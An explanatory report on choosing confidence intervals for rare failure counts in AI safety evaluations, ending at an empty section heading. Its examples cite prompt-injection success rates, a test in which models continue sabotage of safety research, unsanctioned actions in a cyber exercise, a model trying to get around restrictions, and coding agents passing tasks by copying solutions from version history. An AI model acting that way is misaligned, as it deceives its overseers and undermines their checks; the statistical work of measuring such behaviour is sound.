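# Confidence intervals for rare failures in AI safety evaluation

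## Rare failures, counts and error bars

A safety evaluation puts an AI model into situations where it could do harm and counts how often it does. Some of these situations involve an attacker. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help that its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, and a model working for somebody else reads and obeys them. Other evaluations have no attacker and look for misbehaviour that starts with the model, such as sabotage of a research task. In each case, the evaluators run n trials, count the k "successes", meaning trials in which the model failed, and publish the fraction k/n. The most common such figure, the attack success rate, can mean either the fraction of attacks that produced the forbidden behaviour or the fraction of harmful requests for which at least one attack did so.

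A developer or regulator wants to know the underlying rate, the probability that another trial of the same kind would succeed. The published fraction is an estimate of that rate, and a second round of testing on an unchanged model would seldom give exactly the same count. A confidence interval, or error bar, gives the range of underlying rates that are plausible given the count.

Suppose two campaigns (rounds of testing) consist of 200 attempts each. Campaign A ends with no successes and campaign B with two, so the estimated success rates are 0% and 1%. These two results illustrate most of what makes rare failures difficult to report. Habits from ordinary benchmarks, where a model gets hundreds of answers right and hundreds wrong, work poorly for results like these.

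### Why the counts are small

Developers now surround their models with safeguards, and few attacks get through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test report published with the model in July, gives a typical example. Prompt injection attacks against an agent using a web browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on the previous model, Opus 4.8, and in 3.70% on Opus 5, both with extended reasoning switched on. With "auto mode", which adds separate filters on what the model reads and does, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded.

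The other reason is that testing takes a lot of expert time and compute. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack the cyber safeguards of Opus 5, spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of the tasks on its list; a second firm, 10a Labs, spent around 16 hours and completed none. Long agent runs use a lot of compute even without human experts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Opus 5 on simulated corporate networks with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each attempt. It reported ten attempts on one of the networks, so a denominator of ten took up to a billion tokens (own arithmetic).

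### Four published rates

The following rates all come from the Opus 5 card. Where the card gives only a percentage of attempts, I calculated the count in the table.

| Behaviour counted | Successes and trials | Printed rate | Printed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 continues sabotage of safety research (AISI test) | 2 of 1,482 samples | 0.1% | none |
| Prompt injection of Opus 5 in a browser, auto mode on | 0 of 129 scenarios; 0 of 1,290 attempts | 0% | none |
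| Prompt injection of Opus 5 in computer use, no reasoning, no added safeguards | 1 of 14 scenarios; 11 of 2,800 attempts | 0.39% of attempts | none |
| Claude Fable 5 refuses a harmless request | no counts printed | 0.01% | ± 0.01% |

For the first row, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model the beginning of a transcript in which an AI agent was already undermining safety research, and checked whether the model continued the sabotage. The comparison figures were 0.8% for Opus 4.8 and 13.6% for Claude Mythos 5. Zeros are common in these evaluations. AISI also found no unprompted sabotage of research in Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6.

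The table gives an interval only for the row without counts. The interval's half-width equals the estimate, so the range begins at zero. Anthropic warns that its highlighting of the best prompt-injection scores ignores the margin of error, but it prints no margin. In one comparison, switching on a safeguard in the computer-use test seemed to raise the rate from 0.39% to 0.43%. Anthropic explains that this is one more success in 2,800 attempts and indistinguishable from noise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Claude Opus 5.5, likewise describes a slight drop in election-integrity results as within the margin of error.

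It is easy to read too much into a zero reported on its own. The Decoder based the headline of its news report *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* on the 0 of 129. News coverage can also leave out the full number of attempts. VentureBeat reported a 0% success rate "across 200 attempts" for Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, which looks like campaign A. But in the Opus 5 card, 200 is the number of attempts on each coding scenario, so if the Opus 4.6 figure follows the same design, the total is much larger.

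### The binomial model and its conditions

The standard model for such counts is the binomial. If every trial succeeds with the same probability p, the probability of exactly k successes in n trials is

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed. For campaign B, C(200, 2) is 19,900.

The formula requires that the evaluators fix n in advance, that each trial has one of two outcomes, that p is the same in every trial, and that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances of another. Safety evaluations can fall short of each of these conditions. A team that stops at its first success has not fixed n. A human or automated judge has to reduce a long transcript to a yes or a no, and will sometimes get it wrong. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026)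 describes an AISI exercise with 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The count of 10 runs can be binomial, since each run either contains such an action or does not, but the count of 19 actions cannot, because a single run may contain several. The exercise also involved seven different models, so a single p for all the runs is not very plausible.

The problem with assuming a common p is clearer in the computer-use row of the table, where all 11 successes fell in one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had been an independent trial with the same p, the chance of all 11 landing in a single scenario would have been below one in 300 billion (own arithmetic). Evidently one scenario was vulnerable and the other thirteen were much less so, or not at all. The 2,800 attempts are therefore much weaker evidence about a fifteenth scenario than 2,800 independent trials would be. One remedy is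 to use clustered standard errors, which usually widen the error bar to account for such grouping. Every method still starts from the binomial model, and this report assumes that the model's conditions hold for campaigns A and B until it states otherwise.

### The likelihood function

The binomial formula gives the probability of each possible count when p is known. An evaluator is in the opposite position, with a known count and an unknown p. Holding k and n fixed and letting p vary turns the same formula into the likelihood function. For campaign B, leaving out the constant 19,900, it is

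L(p) = p² × (1 − p)¹⁹⁸

The height of this curve at a given p measures how probable two successes in 200 would have been if p were the true rate. The curve is not a probability distribution over p, and its heights are meaningful only relative to each other. It peaks where the slope of its logarithm, 2 ln p + 198 ln(1 − p), is zero. This gives 2/p = 198/(1 − p), so p = 2/200, or 1%. At that rate, 200 attempts would produce exactly two successes 27% of the time.

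The likelihood falls more slowly above its peak at 1% than below it. At a rate of 2% it is still 54% of its maximum, and at 3% it is 16%. At a rate of zero the likelihood is zero, because a model that never fails could not have produced the two observed failures. The rates 1.9% and 0.1% are equally far from the peak, but the likelihood is 59% of its maximum at 1.9% and 6% at 0.1%. Campaign B's results are therefore compatible with rates much further above its estimate than below it.

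Campaign A has the likelihood (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is highest at p = 0 and falls as p increases. At p = 1% it is still 13% of its maximum, so a model with a true failure rate of 1% would produce no failures in about one out of seven campaigns of 200 attempts.

### Confidence, coverage and credibility

A confidence interval comes from a method that turns each possible failure count into a range of rates. The method's coverage is the fraction of many campaigns, repeated under the same conditions, in which the resulting range contains the true rate. A 95% method aims for 95% coverage. The percentage describes how the method performs over many repetitions, because any one computed interval either contains the true rate or doesn't.

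With counts, a method's actual coverage can differ from the intended 95%. An evaluation of 200 attempts has only 201 possible failure counts, so a method can produce at most 201 different intervals, and its actual coverage jumps up and down as the true failure rate changes. Much of the argument about rare failures concerns these jumps, and whether it is acceptable for coverage to fall below 95% at some rates if it is good on average.

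A Bayesian analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which failure rates are plausible before the campaign. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability, so the analyst can say that the rate lies in this range with 95% probability, given the model and the prior. A confidence interval does not justify that statement, although many readers interpret it that way. The credible interval depends on the prior, most strongly when there are few events to outweigh it.

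### The Wald interval

The familiar "plus or minus" is usually a Wald interval. It relies on the fact that a binomial count behaves much like a normally distributed quantity when successes and failures are both numerous. Writing p̂ for the estimate k/n, the 95% version is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n )

The square root is the standard error, which estimates how much p̂ would vary from campaign to campaign. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

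For campaign B the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/200), or 0.70 percentage points, and the interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%. A negative rate is impossible, but cutting the interval off at zero leaves it including zero, which the two observed successes rule out. It also leaves the upper limit unchanged, although the likelihood has its long tail on that side. In any campaign of a few dozen trials or more, one, two or three successes will produce a negative lower limit. The AISI result of 2 in 1,482, for example, gives −0.05% to 0.32% (own arithmetic).

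The formula fails for campaign A. With p̂ = 0 the standard error is zero, so the interval is the single point 0%, however many attempts were made. A model with a true failure rate of 1% yields a zero count in 13% of such campaigns, so the Wald interval misses the true rate at least 13% of the time, well over the intended 5%.

### 68% or 95%, one side or two

Physicists usually report one standard error on each side of an estimate, which covers 68% of a normal distribution. Papers on AI evaluation more often report 95% intervals. Campaign B's result is 1.0% ± 0.7% under the first convention and 1.0% ± 1.4% under the second, and the notation is the same for both. The Opus 5 card labels the error bars on its behavioural audit as 95% intervals, but its tables of refusal rates give a ± with no level. A reader who mistakes a 95% half-width for a standard error will think the measurement is about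 half as precise as it is. If the reader then averages several results, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, that measurement will get about a quarter of its proper weight. The half-width of a symmetric 95% normal interval is 1.96 standard errors, so converting between the two is simple. Asymmetric intervals have no such fixed factor, so anyone who reports one has to state the level.

Anyone relying on a safeguard needs to know how high the failure rate could be and has little use for a lower limit. The appropriate figure is therefore a one-sided upper limit, which assigns the whole 5% allowance for error to the possibility that the true rate lies above it. For campaign A, this limit is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing no failures would be 5%. Solving (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1.5%. A two-sided 95% interval commonly allots 2.5% to each side, and the same calculation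 with 0.025 gives an upper limit of 1.8%. Both limits are valid, but a report has to say which one it gives. The analyst should also choose between them before seeing the count, because choosing afterwards changes the procedure's coverage.

By the same calculation, the browser result of no successes in 129 scenarios gives a one-sided upper limit of 2.3% of scenarios. If all 1,290 attempts counted as independent trials, the limit would be 0.23% of attempts (own arithmetic). The tenfold difference comes only from the choice of trial. Neither limit justifies calling the problem "solved", though the second is much more reassuring. An upper limit is also different from a small observed share. Anthropic writes that Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but that figure is a rounded share of what its monitoring caught and does not bound the underlying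 rate.

Few statisticians would defend an interval of zero width for campaign A, but they disagree about whether its replacement must guarantee the stated coverage at every possible failure rate or only come close on average, whether it should follow the shape of the likelihood, and whether it may use a prior to include knowledge from outside the campaign. The choice also affects how A and B combine into one result, and how much of the interval's interpretation still holds when attempts resemble each other, attackers learn from earlier attempts, and judges make mistakes.

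## The case for normal-approximation error bars

The Wald interval does badly in campaigns A and B because their counts are small. With larger counts the same approach works well, and much of the current advice on error bars for AI evaluations rests on it. That advice goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), in which Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, complained that developers print the best score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error then measures how far the sample's average score is likely to be from the population's. For a safety test, that population might be all the attacks of a given kind that somebody could try.

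A draft guide to automated benchmarks from NIST, the US standards institute, also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov. NIST opened the draft for comment until March 2026.

### One formula for every kind of score

Write sᵢ for the score on trial i and s̄ for the average of n scores. The standard error of the average is

SE = √( Var(s)/n ), with Var(s) = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²/(n − 1)

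and the 95% interval is s̄ ± 1.96 × SE. If every score is 0 or 1, this is almost exactly the Wald interval. But the formula also works when a judge grades harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, or when each score is an average over several attempts. The analyst needs no prior and no model of how the scores are distributed.

The central limit theorem justifies normal-approximation error bars. If scores are independent and come from the same distribution with finite variance, the average of a large number of them is approximately normal, whatever the shape of that distribution. For example, a single trial has only two possible results, pass or fail, but the number of failures in 5,000 trials at a 30% failure rate closely follows a normal distribution.

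The theorem uses the true variance of the scores, which the analyst has to estimate from the data. By Slutsky's theorem, this substitution makes no difference in the limit of large samples. If 1,500 of 5,000 trials succeed, the estimated rate is 30%, with a standard error of 0.65 percentage points. If the true rate were two standard errors higher, the correct standard error would be only about 1% larger than the estimated one.

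For campaign B the substitution does matter. A repeat of the campaign could easily produce one success or four, and the standard error would then be 0.50 or 0.99 percentage points instead of 0.70. A count that is low by chance makes both the estimate too low and the error bar too short, so when the interval misses the true rate, it most likely lies entirely below it. A similar problem occurs when n − k is small, because the variance p(1 − p) also approaches zero as p approaches 1.

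### Trials that come in groups

Miller's formula for clustered standard errors drops the assumption that all trials are independent. It assumes only that the groups are independent of each other. With sᵢ꜀ for the score of trial i in group c, it is

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ꜀ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢ꜀ − s̄)(sⱼ꜀ − s̄) )

SE² is the variance from the ordinary formula. The triple sum takes every pair of different trials in the same group, multiplies their deviations from the overall average, and adds up the products. A product is positive if both scores are on the same side of the average and negative if they are on opposite sides. The factor is 1/n² because the average divides each score by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n².

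If trials in the same group are no more alike than trials from different groups, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If all trials in a group always have the same outcome, each group counts as a single observation. The analyst doesn't have to specify how strong the correlation is, because the formula accounts for it using the data.

Correcting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34, against 0.44 from the ordinary formula. The clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in many languages, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

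The computer-use test of Opus 5, where all 11 successes fell in one scenario, shows how clustering affects the standard error for a rare failure. The estimated rate is 0.39%, with an ordinary standard error of 0.12 percentage points and a clustered one of 0.38 (own arithmetic). The clustered error is nearly as large as the estimate, which is about the relative error a single success would give in ungrouped data. Even 0.38 may be too low. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups.

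Extra attempts on the same prompts reduce the variance of a score only up to a point. Miller splits this variance into a part from differences between prompts and a part from the randomness of the model's answers to each prompt. Making K attempts per prompt divides only the second part by K. In his example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two attempts per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise, and warns that the spread between repeated runs on one set of questions measures only the prediction noise. An evaluator who runs the same 200 prompts five times and reports how much the rate varied has therefore left out the uncertainty about other prompts.

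Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, just to shrink the error bar. This matters for rare failures because a model that gives a forbidden one-word answer 1% of the time, and a harmless one otherwise, would never give the forbidden answer at temperature zero.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Evaluators often want to know whether a new model is safer than the old one. If both models face the same prompts, the analyst can subtract one score from the other on each prompt and compute the standard error of these differences. The variance of the difference on a prompt is

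Var(old − new) = Var(old) + Var(new) − 2 Cov(old, new)

where the covariance Cov is positive if the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. An unpaired comparison leaves out the last term.

Take 100 invented prompts, on which the old model fails 20 times and the new one 12 times:

| | New model fails | New model resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model fails** | 11 | 9 |
| **Old model resists** | 1 | 79 |

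The failure rate has fallen by 8 percentage points. Without pairing, the variance per prompt is 0.160 + 0.106 = 0.266, which gives a standard error of 5.2 points and an interval from −2 to 18. The covariance is 0.11 − 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.086, so pairing reduces the variance to 0.266 − 2 × 0.086 = 0.094. The standard error falls to 3.1 points and the interval runs from 2 to 14. Pairing therefore makes it possible to rule out, from the same data, that the models are equally safe.

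Such gains are common on ordinary benchmarks. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of frontier models. When two models have equal variances, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation, here 30% to 70%. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance and a paired one needs 8. Pairing and also averaging over many answers per question lowers the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. However, his measurements all come from tests of correctness, and he did not apply the clustering correction.

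Pairing reduces the standard error much less when failures are rare. Suppose campaigns A and B had tested their two models on the same 200 prompts. Campaign A's model never failed, so its scores have no variance and cannot covary with those of campaign B's model. The paired standard error is therefore 0.70 percentage points, the same as for campaign B alone, and the difference between the models comes entirely from the two prompts on which campaign B's model failed.

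### How large a sample is large enough

Defenders of the method differ on where it starts to work. Miller asks for "a large number of questions" and gives no minimum for the normal approximation. He does suggest that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, but for a different reason, namely that a smaller test would often miss a real difference of 3 points between two models. That figure comes from his formula for sample size,

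n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance/δ²

where δ is the difference that the evaluator wants to detect with 80% probability. (The paper puts the variance in this example at 1/9, but its own assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement from 969 questions to about 730.) Wang is more permissive and considers the central limit theorem applicable above 100 questions.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), who wrote the main criticism of Miller's advice in *Position*, accept that the method works well on benchmarks with thousands of examples and usually suffices wherever its assumptions hold. They object to its use on small, specialised tests, where the intervals in their simulations were too short. They decline to name a sample size at which the method becomes safe, because it depends too much on the context. In their view, an analyst may as well use methods that work for both large and small samples.

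For a pass-or-fail score with a rate near 50%, thousands of trials are ample. For rare failures, n is the wrong number to look at. Dividing the standard error by the estimate gives

SE/p̂ = √( (1 − p̂)/k )

For small rates, the relative standard error is nearly 1/√k, where k is the number of successes, so it hardly depends on the number of attempts, n. Two successes in 200 attempts give a relative standard error of 70%, and two in 20,000 give 71%. The Wald interval for the larger campaign, from −0.004% to 0.024%, has almost the same shape as the interval for the smaller one, at a hundredth of the scale. The binomial distribution's skew also depends on the expected number of successes and hardly at all on n, so the normal curve fits no better in the larger campaign.

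A defender could fairly call an error of 0.007 percentage points tiny when the purpose is to rank models on a leaderboard. That defense is less convincing for a safeguard that will face a million attacks, where the estimate of 0.01% means 100 successful attacks and the upper limit means about 240. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% takes about 100 successes, or about a million attempts at a true rate of 0.01%. Comparisons also need large samples. By Miller's formula, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes some 4,700 independent attempts on each model (own arithmetic).

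The clustering and pairing formulas still give a zero-width interval at k = 0, because every score's deviation from the average is then zero.

### Adding pseudo-counts

Agresti and Coull proposed a simple adjustment in 1998. For a 95% interval, the analyst adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data and applies the Wald formula to k + 2 successes in n + 4 trials. The number two is rounded from 1.96²/2, or about 1.92. The added counts move the centre of the interval towards 50% and keep the standard error above zero.

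With the adjustment, Campaign A has 2 successes in 204 trials, and its interval runs from −0.4% to 2.3%. An evaluator can cut off the negative part and report 0% to 2.3%. This is somewhat wider than necessary, since the exact two-sided upper limit is 1.8%. Campaign B has 4 successes in 204 trials, and its interval runs from 0.06% to 3.9%, which no longer includes zero. The adjusted rates of 1% and 2% are only for constructing the intervals, and the published estimates should remain 0% and 1%.

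### Working on the log-odds scale

The other repair keeps the normal approximation but applies it to the logarithm of the odds, ln(k/(n − k)). Odds can be any positive number, so their logarithm has no lower or upper bound for an interval to cross. The standard error on this scale is

SE(log-odds) = √( 1/k + 1/(n − k) )

The formula comes from the delta method, which multiplies the standard error of the rate by the slope of the transformation. For campaign B, the log-odds are −4.60 with a standard error of 0.71. The 95% interval runs from −5.99 to −3.20, which converts to rates of 0.25% to 3.9%. The interval now extends 0.75 percentage points below the estimate and 2.9 above it, so it stretches further upward, as the likelihood does.

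Without an adjustment, the method fails for campaign A because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and 1/k is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a success and half a failure, which gives an interval from 0.016% to 3.8%. The lower limit excludes a rate of zero even though no attack succeeded, and the upper limit is about twice the exact one.

| Method | Campaign A (0 of 200) | Campaign B (2 of 200) |
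|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.4% to 2.4% |
| Agresti–Coull, two added to each side | −0.4% to 2.3% | 0.06% to 3.9% |
| Log-odds | undefined | 0.25% to 3.9% |
| Log-odds, one half added to each side | 0.016% to 3.8% | 0.36% to 4.2% |

Of these methods, Agresti–Coull is the most useful at k = 0, and the log-odds interval describes the asymmetry better once there are a few successes. Both lose some of the original approach's appeal because they apply only to pass-or-fail counts, not to scores of every kind. They are also hard to combine with the clustering formula. In the computer-use test, an analyst adding two successes and two failures would have to decide which of the 14 scenarios they belong to, and the width of the interval would depend on that choice.

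## The case for Wilson and exact binomial intervals

Pseudo-counts and log-odds adjust the normal approximation where it is inaccurate. Statisticians who judge an interval by its coverage prefer to go back to the binomial distribution, and they think small counts require only a better binomial formula.

The standard for these intervals goes back to *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934). Clopper and Pearson wrote that a single estimate is of little use without a measure of its reliability. That measure had traditionally been a standard error or something similar, but they asked for two limits that enclose the true rate in a specified percentage of repeated samples.

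Anyone can check whether a method meets this standard. For a given true rate, the method's coverage is the sum of the binomial probabilities of all counts whose intervals contain that rate. Neither the interval nor the check needs a prior, so a developer and a regulator who agree on k, n and the method will get the same limits, which is an advantage when the developer would like those limits to be low.

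### Wilson's interval

The Wald interval computes the standard error at the estimate p̂, as if p̂ were the true rate. The method that Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, introduced keeps the normal approximation but tests each possible rate p with the standard error that would hold if p were true. The interval consists of all the rates that pass the test

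|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √( p(1 − p)/n )

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides and collecting the powers of p gives

(1 + z²/n) p² − (2p̂ + z²/n) p + p̂² ≤ 0

The left side is a quadratic in p, and its two roots are the limits of the interval:

p = [ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For campaign B, the limits are 0.27% and 3.57%. The standard error would be 0.37 percentage points if the true rate were 0.27%, and 1.31 points if it were 3.57%. Each limit is 1.96 times its own standard error from the estimate, so the interval extends 0.73 points below the estimate and 2.57 points above it.

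For campaign A, p̂ is zero and the roots are 0 and z²/(n + z²). The interval runs from 0% to 1.88%.

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), which is the success rate after adding the 1.92 successes and 1.92 failures that Agresti and Coull rounded to two. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) describes this shift as a bias towards 50% in small samples and notes that the Wilson interval converges to the Wald interval as n grows. When failures are rare, convergence can require a very large n. In campaign B, with two successes in 20,000 attempts, the midpoint is still nearly twice the estimate because the formula adds almost as many successes as were observed.

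### The exact interval

The Clopper–Pearson interval does without the normal approximation. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count of k or lower would have a probability of 2.5%. For campaign B, this means adding the binomial probabilities of zero, one and two successes:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ + 200p(1 − p)¹⁹⁹ + 19,900p²(1 − p)¹⁹⁸ = 0.025

The solution is p = 3.57%. The lower limit is the rate at which a count of k or higher would have a probability of 2.5%. Two or more successes means any result except zero or one, so the equation is

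1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰ − 200p(1 − p)¹⁹⁹ = 0.025

and p = 0.12%. Software finds both limits from the beta distribution. The lower one is the 2.5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and the upper one is the 97.5% quantile with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

For campaign A, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is the two-sided limit calculated earlier, 1.83%.

| Method | Campaign A (0 of 200) | Campaign B (2 of 200) |
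|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 0% to 1.88% | 0.27% to 3.57% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 1.83% | 0.12% to 3.57% |

The coverage guarantee follows from the construction. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval lies entirely below the true rate only if, at that rate, the probability of the observed count or a lower one is under 2.5%. This happens in less than 2.5% of campaigns. By the same argument, the interval lies entirely above the true rate in less than 2.5% of campaigns, so it misses the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is.

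Wilson and exact binomial intervals are asymmetric about k/n and extend further on the side where the likelihood has its longer tail. An evaluator who only wants to avoid a misleading "plus or minus" can therefore use either of these standard methods.

### The rule of three

When no trial succeeds, the one-sided upper limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For campaign A it gives 1.5%, against an exact value of 1.49%. The approximation is always slightly above the exact limit, so it is conservative. For a two-sided 95% interval, the 3 becomes about 3.7.

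The equation also shows how much testing a claim needs, a use that Clopper and Pearson had in mind when they published charts for planning sample sizes. Suppose a developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below 0.1%. If no trial fails, the required number of trials is the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

So the claim requires 2,995 independent trials without a failure. The 1,290 browser attempts on Opus 5 would not be enough, even if all of them were independent. A claim of "below 0.01%" requires 29,956 such trials.

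These numbers assume no failures. The 0.1% claim needs about 4,740 trials if the plan allows one failure and about 6,300 if it allows two. A model's true failure rate also has to be well below the claimed limit for the model to have a good chance of passing. With a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, it would get through 2,995 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it would do so 74% of the time.

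Wilson's formula is a poor choice for this calculation. The one-sided version uses z = 1.645, which makes the upper limit at zero failures about 2.7/n and reduces the required number of trials to 2,703. But a model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would pass that test 6.7% of the time, more than the 5% that the developer's claim allows.

### Guaranteed coverage or a narrower interval

If a model with a true failure rate of 1% is tested 200 times, the 95% Wilson intervals for zero to four failures contain the true rate, and these counts have a total probability of 94.8%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for five failures also contains it, which raises the coverage to 98.4%. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether coverage below 95% is worse than coverage above it.

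Exact intervals never have coverage below the stated level. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulatory authorities require them for this reason. The paper adds that an exact method seems reasonable because the binomial distribution is often known to describe the data accurately, whereas most continuous distributions in statistics are approximations. The drawback of exact intervals is their extra width. An evaluator who reports an unnecessarily wide interval discards some of the information from the trials.

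Agresti and Coull (1998) favored approximate intervals over exact ones. They found that Wilson's interval performed much better than Wald's, and argued that in many applications even the normal approximation was preferable to Clopper–Pearson. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) called the Wald interval's coverage "chaotic" and said that the usual textbook rules for when the interval is safe to use "cannot be trusted". After comparing the coverage and length of several alternatives, they recommended Wilson's interval or the Bayesian interval with a Jeffreys prior for small n, and Agresti–Coull for larger n.

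Their advice about larger n is less useful for rare failures. When there are no failures in n trials, the upper limit is about 4.8/n for the Agresti–Coull interval and about 3.8/n for the Wilson interval, so the Agresti–Coull limit stays about a quarter higher however large n is.

The critics have a good case that the exact interval is too cautious about rare failures. In a campaign of 200 attempts, even a count of zero gives an upper limit of 1.83%. If the true rate is below 1.83%, the interval can never lie entirely below the true rate, so the 2.5% allowance for that error goes unused and the coverage is at least 97.5%. An analyst who needs only an upper limit can avoid this by reporting the one-sided limit.

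But the exact interval's extra width does little harm, because it is all at the lower end. For campaign B, the two methods have the same upper limit to two decimal places, but Wilson's interval starts at 0.27% and the exact one at 0.12%. Few decisions about a safeguard depend on that difference. For campaign A, the exact upper limit is slightly lower than Wilson's. The choice matters more in very short tests. AISI reported ten attempts without a success on one of its simulated networks, for which Wilson's upper limit would be 28% and the exact one 31%.

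For a safety claim that depends on an upper limit, the exact interval guarantees at least its stated coverage with almost no drawback. Wilson's interval is a reasonable choice for comparing many models in a table, where average coverage close to 95% may be enough, although its coverage falls well below 95% at some very low failure rates. Agresti and Coull's preference for the normal approximation over the exact interval cannot extend to campaign A, where the Wald interval has zero width.

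However, the guarantee depends on the binomial model being accurate. The 2013 paper's point that the model is often known to be accurate is much weaker for safety evaluations. When trials are correlated, as in the computer-use test of Opus 5, both formulas give intervals that are too narrow.

### Wilson intervals in recent evaluations

Several papers from 2026 report Wilson intervals, and most of those that explain the choice mention rates near 0% or 100%. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreaks, prefers Wilson to Wald because very low attack success rates are common when a defence is nearly perfect. *AgentCIScope* (2026), which measures how often AI agents leak private information, reports a Wilson interval for every leakage rate from its 936 tasks. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta use Wilson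 for repeated runs of one task configuration because the Wald interval has zero width when all runs succeed or all fail.

Two of the papers explain why they did not use the exact interval. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI models that control robots, says that Wilson is tighter and remains stable near 0 or 1. Wilson is tighter for many counts, but when there are no violations in more than about 45 trials, the two-sided exact interval is narrower (own arithmetic). *HealthCraft* (2026), a simulated emergency department for testing medical AI, argues that with about 200 trials Wilson is less conservative than Clopper–Pearson without its coverage becoming too low. This is nearly right at a true rate of 1%, where Wilson's coverage is 94.8%, but not at the much lower rates where its coverage dips.

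Researchers also have to decide what counts as a trial. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the unsafe-response rate both among all prompts and among the prompts a model answered. For the second rate, n is the number of answers, so a model that refuses more often gets a wider interval. *The Great Pretender* ran 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and used n = 5,000 in the formula, which treats five attempts on one prompt as independent. D'Oro and colleagues warn against treating related tasks as independent, and use Wilson only at the lowest level of their analysis.

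Reporting a Wilson interval as a single half-width can undo its main advantage. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tests a defence against jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, reports each of its Wilson intervals this way. This does little harm when the rate is near 50%. For campaign B, however, the half-width is 1.65 percentage points, and a reader who applies it to the 1% estimate gets a range from −0.65% to 2.65%. That range again includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is almost a full percentage point too low. Printing both limits avoids the problem.

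Wilson intervals are most informative when the observed count is zero. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often coding agents passed a task by exploiting a flaw in the test, for example by copying the solution from the project's version history. On the benchmark SWEBench Pro, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 71 of 104 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 0 of 96. The Wilson interval for GPT-6 Astra ends at 3.8%, far below the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, which starts at 59%. On Terminal-Bench, another set of agent tasks, the count fell from 10 of 78 to 0 of 68. The intervals there, 7.1% to 22% and 0% to 5.3%, are closer but still do not overlap (own arithmetic).

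In the same paper, Luo and colleagues list a rise in the Terminal-Bench rate, from 1.49% for Claude Fable 5 to 2.99% for Fable 5.1, among the results consistent with more cheating by newer models. The percentages match one and two tasks out of 67. The Wilson intervals are 0.3% to 8.0% and 0.8% to 10.2% (own arithmetic), so the doubling is very weak evidence of any change.

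## The case for likelihood-based asymmetric intervals

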